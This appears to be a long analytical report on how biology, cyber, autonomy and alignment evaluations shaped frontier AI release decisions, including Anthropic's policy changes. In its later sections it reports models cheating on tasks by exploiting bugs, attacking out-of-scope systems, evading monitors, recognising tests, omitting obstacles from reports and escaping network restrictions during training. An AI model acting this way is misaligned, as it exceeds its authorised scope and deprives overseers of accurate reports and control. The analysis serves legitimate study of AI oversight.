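The Opus 4 result was 2.53, below the bound of 2.8, and every participant made errors that would have ruined the plan. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was too close to the bound to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The statistics support that caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations among nine people per group, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins of error for the averages, it is about 1.4 to 4.4. Either way, this trial alone gives roughly a one-in-three chance that the true uplift was above 2.8. A committee could clear the model at those odds only if a false pass were less than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

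For Sonnet 4, the same two readings give upper limits of about 2.5 and 3.0. The first is low enough to clear the model, but the second is slightly too high. Participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one.

The trial could clear a model or fail to clear it, but it could not have shown that a model was over the upper bound of five times the control group's score. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A harder grading scheme, on which the control group scored below 20%, would have fixed this.

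### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

Anthropic's policy allowed the lower level of protection only if the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the thresholds for the higher level. An ambiguous result therefore required the higher level, whereas most developers' policies did not specify what to do in that case.

The rule also made sense because a false alarm would do little harm and could be reversed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the checking models needed a moderate amount of extra computing and would sometimes block legitimate requests. The company could still launch on time, and it could return to ASL-2 if it later found that Opus 4 didn't need the protections. OpenAI could not reverse the release of gpt-oss if tests had wrongly cleared the model, so it had at least as much reason to require evidence of safety first.

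Anthropic did not rely on the uplift trial alone, and its other biology tests disagreed with one another.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Multiple-choice virology | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

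The multiple-choice test couldn't help distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, because the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on it. The weapons questions didn't distinguish them either. Outside specialists who questioned the models for several days found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but found no significant increase from Sonnet 4.

One difference in how Anthropic treated the two models is hard to defend. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, a range that called for additional evaluation. Anthropic wrote that the model remained below the level that would rule ASL-3 in. But to keep ASL-2, the policy required Sonnet 4 to be sufficiently far below the danger level, and these two tests did not show that it was. The specialists' findings and the uplift trial may have supplied the missing evidence, though Anthropic was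 still planning more analysis of the trial when it released the model.

### Did the trial change the decision?

Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described the launch as the first real test of the company's 2023 pledge not to release certain models until it had safeguards to match. The test was easy in one sense, because the safeguards were ready. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections whether or not it had found them necessary, because it wanted practice running them before it had to.

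For Opus 4, the trial had almost no chance of changing the level of protection at launch. Anthropic would have applied ASL-3 whether the uplift was 1.5, 2.5 or 4. But the result did help Anthropic decide whether it could later remove the protections.

The trial mattered more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4, although Opus 4 received most of the attention. The earlier decision did not cover Sonnet 4, the less capable model, so a higher uplift could have led the company to move it from ASL-2 to ASL-3.

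Anthropic could have tested Opus 4 more precisely with larger groups, but at considerable cost. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the true uplift is 2.53, a trial would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below 2.8, allowing a 5% chance of a false pass. A model well below that bound needs far fewer people. If the true uplift is 1.7, nine per group is enough. Anthropic had little reason to pay for a larger trial when it had already built the protections.

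### How Anthropic judged later models

Once its flagship models had ASL-3 protections, Anthropic turned to the next threshold, ASL-4, which concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes rather than people with basic training. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 that August, it grouped its main biology tests under the heading of ruling out ASL-4. A later Anthropic system card includes a virology uplift trial at the ASL-4 level.

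By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was calling its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8.

Judging a new model against an earlier one saves much testing, because a model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor doesn't need a new decision. But any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Small increases in risk can also go unnoticed, which is why Anthropic declined in the Opus 4 system card to treat one biology test as strong evidence against ASL-4. The company could limit both problems by running a full uplift trial on every third or fourth flagship model.

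### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the ASL-3 decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and asked whether developers' tests capture an amateur's real chances of developing a biological weapon. Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to complete the experiment, and Anthropic itself called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices do the laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

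Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI models, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

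The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Uplift on a typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

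The two upper limits of 2.62 come from different analyses and match by coincidence. The core-sequence ratio uses only the nine people who finished. Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the trial. It gives an 85.5% chance that AI helped at least a little.

AI seems to have helped people get started more than it helped them finish. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning, one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

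The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of completion at the rate observed in the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds was only about 36%.

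### Which decisions can the laboratory trial support?

Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift a committee would accept. The table gives the approximate chance that the true uplift on a typical task exceeds each of three possible limits, assuming the uncertainty around the pooled estimate is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The last column applies the earlier rule for loss ratios.

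| Highest acceptable uplift | Chance that the true uplift is higher | Clear the models only if the loss ratio is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 41% | 1.4 |
| 2× | 13% | 6.6 |
| 2.8× | 1.5% | 65 |

A committee with a loss ratio of 30 could clear these models for novices like these if it would accept an uplift of 2.8, but not if its limit was 2. It could not reach either decision just from knowing that the main result was "not significant", which is how a busy reader might summarise the trial.

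A limit on the absolute increase gives a more reassuring answer. The difference in completion rates for the core sequence was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7. A committee with a limit of 10 points could conclude that the increase was below it, because hardly anyone in either group finished. That conclusion may not hold for other groups. If a more persistent group had a 30% chance of success without AI, an uplift factor of 1.42 would add almost 13 points.

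The trial provides a much weaker basis for decisions about later models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. Developers had released more capable models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

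If mid-2025 models had tripled the completion rate, a committee could reasonably have assumed that later models would help at least as much, and tightened safeguards without waiting for another trial. A reassuring result doesn't show that later models will help as little, so it can't justify removing ASL-3 protections from a 2026 flagship. It also doesn't establish that those protections are necessary.

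The result is more useful to people who design tests or write rules, because it gives them good reason not to treat a model's high score on biology questions as proof that novices can do the work. It also makes the gpt-oss decision look somewhat safer in hindsight, at least for novices, since models that beat experts on several written tests helped novices only modestly in the laboratory. A trained biologist might get more out of the same models, because a biologist is better at recognising wrong answers.

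### What better designs would have needed

| | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Anthropic's Claude 4 models | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to publish the weights | Whether to apply ASL-3 | None in particular |
| Decision rule | Internal thresholds that outsiders can't check | ASL-3 unless the model is clearly below the threshold | None, though they registered the main outcome |
| Result that could have changed the choice | Retraining takes the model to High | Higher uplift from Sonnet 4 | A large uplift might have led others to tighten safeguards |
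| What followed | OpenAI published the weights | ASL-3 for Opus 4, ASL-2 for Sonnet 4 | No decision depended on the trial |

Anthropic came closest to having a full decision rule. Its policy specified what to do when the evidence was unclear, but not how to treat statistical uncertainty in its uplift bounds. Anthropic could have required the upper end of a 95% interval for uplift to be below 2.8. That rule would have placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 without a debate about whether an uplift of 2.53 was "sufficiently close", and it would have required Anthropic to settle Sonnet 4's case just as explicitly.

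OpenAI's study mainly needed published thresholds, including how large a lead over other open models would count as significant. It also lacked a convincing positive control. OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology in July 2025, but Wallace and colleagues did not include it in their comparisons. If ChatGPT Agent had also scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, a low score from gpt-oss would have been much less reassuring. A small uplift trial with the retrained model would have helped too, since the release of gpt-oss was permanent and OpenAI could choose its date.

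To rule out a doubling in the completion rate, Hong and colleagues needed either far more people or an outcome that more of them could reach. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group finished, a trial would need about 365 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, while limiting the chance of missing a real one to 5%. Measuring an intermediate step that 30% of people reach without AI would require only about 60 per group, fewer than this trial had, but researchers would have to argue separately that reaching that step brings someone closer to causing harm.

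Speed is harder to fix because eight weeks of laboratory work and several months of analysis take longer than most release decisions. One option is to keep a laboratory running and repeat the study with new participants whenever a developer finishes a flagship model, using a decision rule and analysis agreed in advance. A committee could then have a preliminary result within weeks, and the results from earlier models would help it judge whether a cheaper test could have produced the same result.

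## What did cyber, autonomy and alignment tests change?

Cyber tests can come much closer than biological ones to measuring the harm itself, because testers can let a model break into a copy of a company's network and see how far it gets. By the spring of 2026, the best models had begun to pass some of the hardest cyber tests, and developers had to decide how to respond.

### A simulated attack on a company network

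The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a *cyber range*, or practice network for attacks, called "The Last Ones" that imitates a company's internal systems. A model has to complete 32 steps to take them over. AISI gives the model a fixed budget of *tokens*, the small units of text that models read and write, and counts the steps it completes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) brings together the results for successive models.

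| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

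GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens, and the other models had 100 million. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were levelling off, so a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who uses more.

The networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A takeover therefore shows that a model can compromise a weakly defended company's network, but not whether it could compromise a bank's network while staff are monitoring it. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. With both ranges completed, the institute is building harder ones with active defences, according to The Decoder.

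Ten attempts can show that a model is able to take over the network, but not that it is unable to. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of models with no takeovers as below 5%. But ten straight failures rule out only rates above about 26% (with 95% confidence), and it would take 59 straight failures to show that the rate is below 5%. The average number of steps is better evidence of progress between models, because it also uses information from failed attempts.

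### Two companies' responses in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Anterola and colleagues compare the responses to show why formal thresholds matter. OpenAI's framework has a High threshold for models that can, for example, automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The company classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards, and offered a trusted-access programme. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy had put off setting one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Mythos Preview did better on the range but triggered no procedure under the policy.

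This account mistakenly compares six takeovers by Mythos Preview with two by GPT-5.5. The six came from the newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI reported on in May. In April the comparison was three to two, which is almost no evidence about which model was more dangerous. Even six to two would be weak evidence. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and had eight successes between them, a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time.

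The range result probably did not decide how OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 either. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February, when GPT-5.3 Codex still failed to complete the range. By April, OpenAI would have needed good evidence to treat a stronger model as below High, and two takeovers of an undefended network did not provide it.

Anthropic also restricted access without a formal threshold. Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the company held Mythos Preview back from public release, suggesting that the model was too dangerous. Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber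 capabilities* after that announcement, so its publication can't have prompted the restriction, though Anthropic had its own tests and may have seen AISI's results earlier.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Formal cyber threshold | Yes | No |
| Takeovers reported in April | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Response | Release with safeguards and a trusted-access programme | No public release, with access for partners |

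Anthropic, which had no threshold, therefore imposed the tighter limits. This weakens the claim that a strong response requires a threshold, but outsiders could not predict what Anthropic would do. They also cannot tell which result would lead it to lift the restriction, and they cannot hold it to the same standard next time.

### A common threshold for cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues propose that any full takeover within 100 million tokens should trigger stronger safeguards at every company. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds nothing, because a single success meets the requirement under the method they name. A single takeover is still a reasonable trigger, since it proves that the model can do it. The bigger problem is that the test can miss capable models, because one with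 a 5% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

They also estimate the extra damage a public release might cause by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracting the damage that would have happened without AI. For a model like Mythos Preview, they get $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage at which California's law counts a single incident as catastrophic. To keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce dangerous access to about 1.5% of its level under a public release.

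Most of the inputs are the team's own guesses, and the estimate leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. It starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, but the true figure could be as low as $100 billion. The extra damage would then still be about $13.6 billion, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion about public access. The choice of limit matters more, because California's $1 billion applies to one incident, while about 73% of the estimated damage comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, each of which does far less damage. A regulator would need to choose a limit for total yearly damage before using this method in a decision rule.

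### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

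The evidence became stronger over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score leaves no room to measure further progress, and OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included some of the answers. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

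OpenAI still had to use its judgement when it declared Astra Critical on 1 September, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. The designation is easy to defend, since a false alarm would mainly have led to some delay and extra safeguards. But the rough August result probably changed more than the firm September one, because it had already led OpenAI to pause some work and strengthen its controls.

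The release decision then depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders cannot tell whether 80% would have delayed the launch.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

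In November, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions for GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. On an updated test using recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. In tests by Irregular, a security firm, no model could attack a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, so those tests can still measure further progress.

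### METR's time horizon

To measure how much a model can do on its own, METR estimates its *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's contractors do most of the tasks to establish this, models attempt them, and METR fits a curve relating task length to success. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve is:

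log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope, *b*, determines how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and could complete tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.57, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. The model would have about a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task.

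METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by acquiring resources and surviving outside human control. It extended the recent trend in time horizons and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, then allowed for up to 20 hours. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

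The report gives a horizon that METR finds reassuring, but does not say how long a horizon would have to be before anyone should act. The decision rule is therefore incomplete, and METR published it at the same time as the result.

### When is an imprecise measurement enough?

An imprecise measurement can still settle a decision if every plausible value is on the same side of the threshold. METR's 2025 estimate, for example, had a 95% interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR found several reasons why the true figure might be higher. Some tasks were faulty, and the model had sometimes cheated, for instance by exploiting a bug instead of solving the problem. When METR removed the faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. All of these values were below the 20-hour threshold, so nobody had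 to resolve the disagreement about scoring.

GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to assess. In June, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
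| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The rule about plausible values does not explain the conclusion, because the figures fall on both sides of 20 hours and METR had not stated a higher threshold. The middle estimate would settle the question only if the dangerous level were above 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

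That argument is reasonable, since earlier models had not automated AI research and this one seemed to be a modest step beyond them. But outsiders can't check it well, because some of the evidence came from OpenAI and METR again needed the company's approval to publish. METR says it didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, and it warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

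Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated had a drawback. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would not have solved this problem. METR would have learned more by fixing the loopholes and running those tasks again.

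### Has AI research doubled in speed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research raises a different measurement problem because one of its criteria is that AI progress doubles in speed. In the company's example, that means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one.

Automation might speed up algorithmic progress much more than the construction of data centres. If computing power still grew threefold, as in a normal year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so achieving three years of progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one would require research to go three times as fast.

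A survey asking staff how much faster they work would not be enough to establish this. Suppose coding is half of research work and a model makes it five times as fast. Research as a whole then goes only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. METR makes a similar argument about its own criterion of a tenfold speed-up. Checking and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would have needed to write it, which would prevent a tenfold speed-up even if the model wrote the code instantly. METR also found little or no productivity benefit in an early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers, although models could already complete coding tasks that took people an hour.

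Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring the rate of progress directly. Evaluators would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. This avoids estimating how much each employee benefits, and it still works when a particular benchmark is too easy, as long as the overall measure can still rise.

METR's data show how hard it is to detect a change of this size from one model. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run, but about every four months more recently. The recent pace is 1.75 times as fast, close to the twofold acceleration that concerns Anthropic. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result fell between the two trends and was statistically compatible with both.

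After a year, a four-month doubling time produces an eightfold increase and a seven-month doubling time produces about a 3.3-fold increase, a 2.4-fold difference. METR's interval for this one model already ran from less than half its estimate to more than twice its estimate. Comparing several models helps, partly because much of the error affects all of them in the same way. But the comparison takes time, so a developer that waits for a clear break in the trend may not learn that progress has doubled until months after it happened. The developer would still have to show that automation was the cause.

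Anthropic therefore has to argue its case from several kinds of evidence, and outsiders can review the argument, as METR did for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report.

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement has already affected how it uses GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it released at the High level. Before expanding Astra's use inside the company, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of the company's research environments and set up a central system that can stop the model's tasks, according to Infobae.

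### How well does Astra stay within its limits?

Capability tests can't show whether a model will use its abilities without permission. OpenAI built a test for this after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July. The test gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and left nearby systems vulnerable, to see whether the models would attack those instead.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch announcement two days later gave 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's rate was zero in both.) OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

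AISI found almost the opposite in a different simulation. Before Astra's public release, it tested whether models would carry out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks*, which plant harmful code in software that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs, Astra continued after being told that anything not on a list was out of bounds.

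AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. OpenAI also switched off its safeguards in its own test, so their absence doesn't explain why the comparison between the models reversed. More likely, the tests measure different things. Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone on an impossible task without learning to respect limits in general. Anyone using OpenAI's result in a safety case would have to show that it applies in other situations, and AISI's result is evidence that it doesn't.

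The low rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests are also harder to interpret because Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In June, METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's tests don't show that Astra has evaded detection on its own initiative, but they make that harder to rule out.

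### The release OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. But it was better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. These changes may be related, since a model that persists through obstacles may also persist when a rule requires it to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release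 over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep the same underlying model for later versions, with further training to reward the right behaviour.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch of its flagship model, which is strong evidence that an alignment test can change a release decision. But the company was also responding to another incident that month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different model had got around network restrictions during training, and OpenAI had stopped training and tool use for its most capable models. Without that incident, the same test results might not have stopped the release.

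OpenAI had at least disclosed what kinds of test it runs. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. But Jain's reported remarks include neither GPT-6.1 Astra's scores nor the scores it needed, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

The missing figures became more important when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

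| Model | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | Released? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse at staying within scope and at reporting what it did | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit obstacles from reports | Yes |

Inaccurate reporting therefore helped stop one release but not the next. The omissions may have been less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's false accounts, the failure to stay within scope may have mattered most in September, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. Without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

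GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its "similar" scores less reassuring. Before it tests the next model, OpenAI could publish a maximum rate for unauthorised actions and another for misleading reports. It could instead require each model to do at least as well as the last one on every alignment test, but that rule would have blocked this release. OpenAI may reasonably consider it too strict, since a small decline on one test can be worth accepting for a large improvement on another.

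## Why do some results fail to change the decision?

OpenAI had published no limit for misleading reports when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether it overrode a bad result or saw an acceptable one. Even with a clear limit, a result can fail to change the decision because someone moves the limit, the result arrives too late, nobody can or will act on it, or the decision-maker trusts other evidence more.

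### No threshold was set

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, defined the safeguards called ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, because the company expected to know more by the time it needed them. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in discrete levels. The same update added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. A test could therefore have shown that a model had crossed the new threshold without settling what Anthropic had to do next.

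A written threshold can also be too vague to use. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, because its policy required caution when in doubt. It had also hoped such results would persuade governments and other developers to act, but found that its uncertainty made the case weak. The evidence was not enough for governments, which had no rule requiring caution when in doubt.

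### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment.

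The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

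Williams and Freund report a further justification for the policy change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Without those consequences, the company can describe a danger more candidly, but the description has less effect on what the company does.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In other cases, it has to include a bad result in a public Risk Report and explain why it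 is going ahead. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this doesn't specify which results would lead it to pause. To know whether a result could stop Anthropic, an experimenter now needs evidence about its competitors as well as its model.

Critics questioned the new policy's credibility more than its details. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite, recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Williams and Freund worry that a report of unacceptable risk will not alarm anyone the way a pause would have,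 and that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

But the pledge was weaker than many people had thought. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the company for letting people believe the promise was firm.

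### When is a changed threshold a lesson learned?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, wants people to judge each change on its merits. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but that policy changes shouldn't be hard in general, because people who fear making changes will also avoid admitting mistakes. But outsiders often lack the information to judge the merits, and the company making the change may benefit from it. Outsiders therefore have good reason to be suspicious until they see the evidence.

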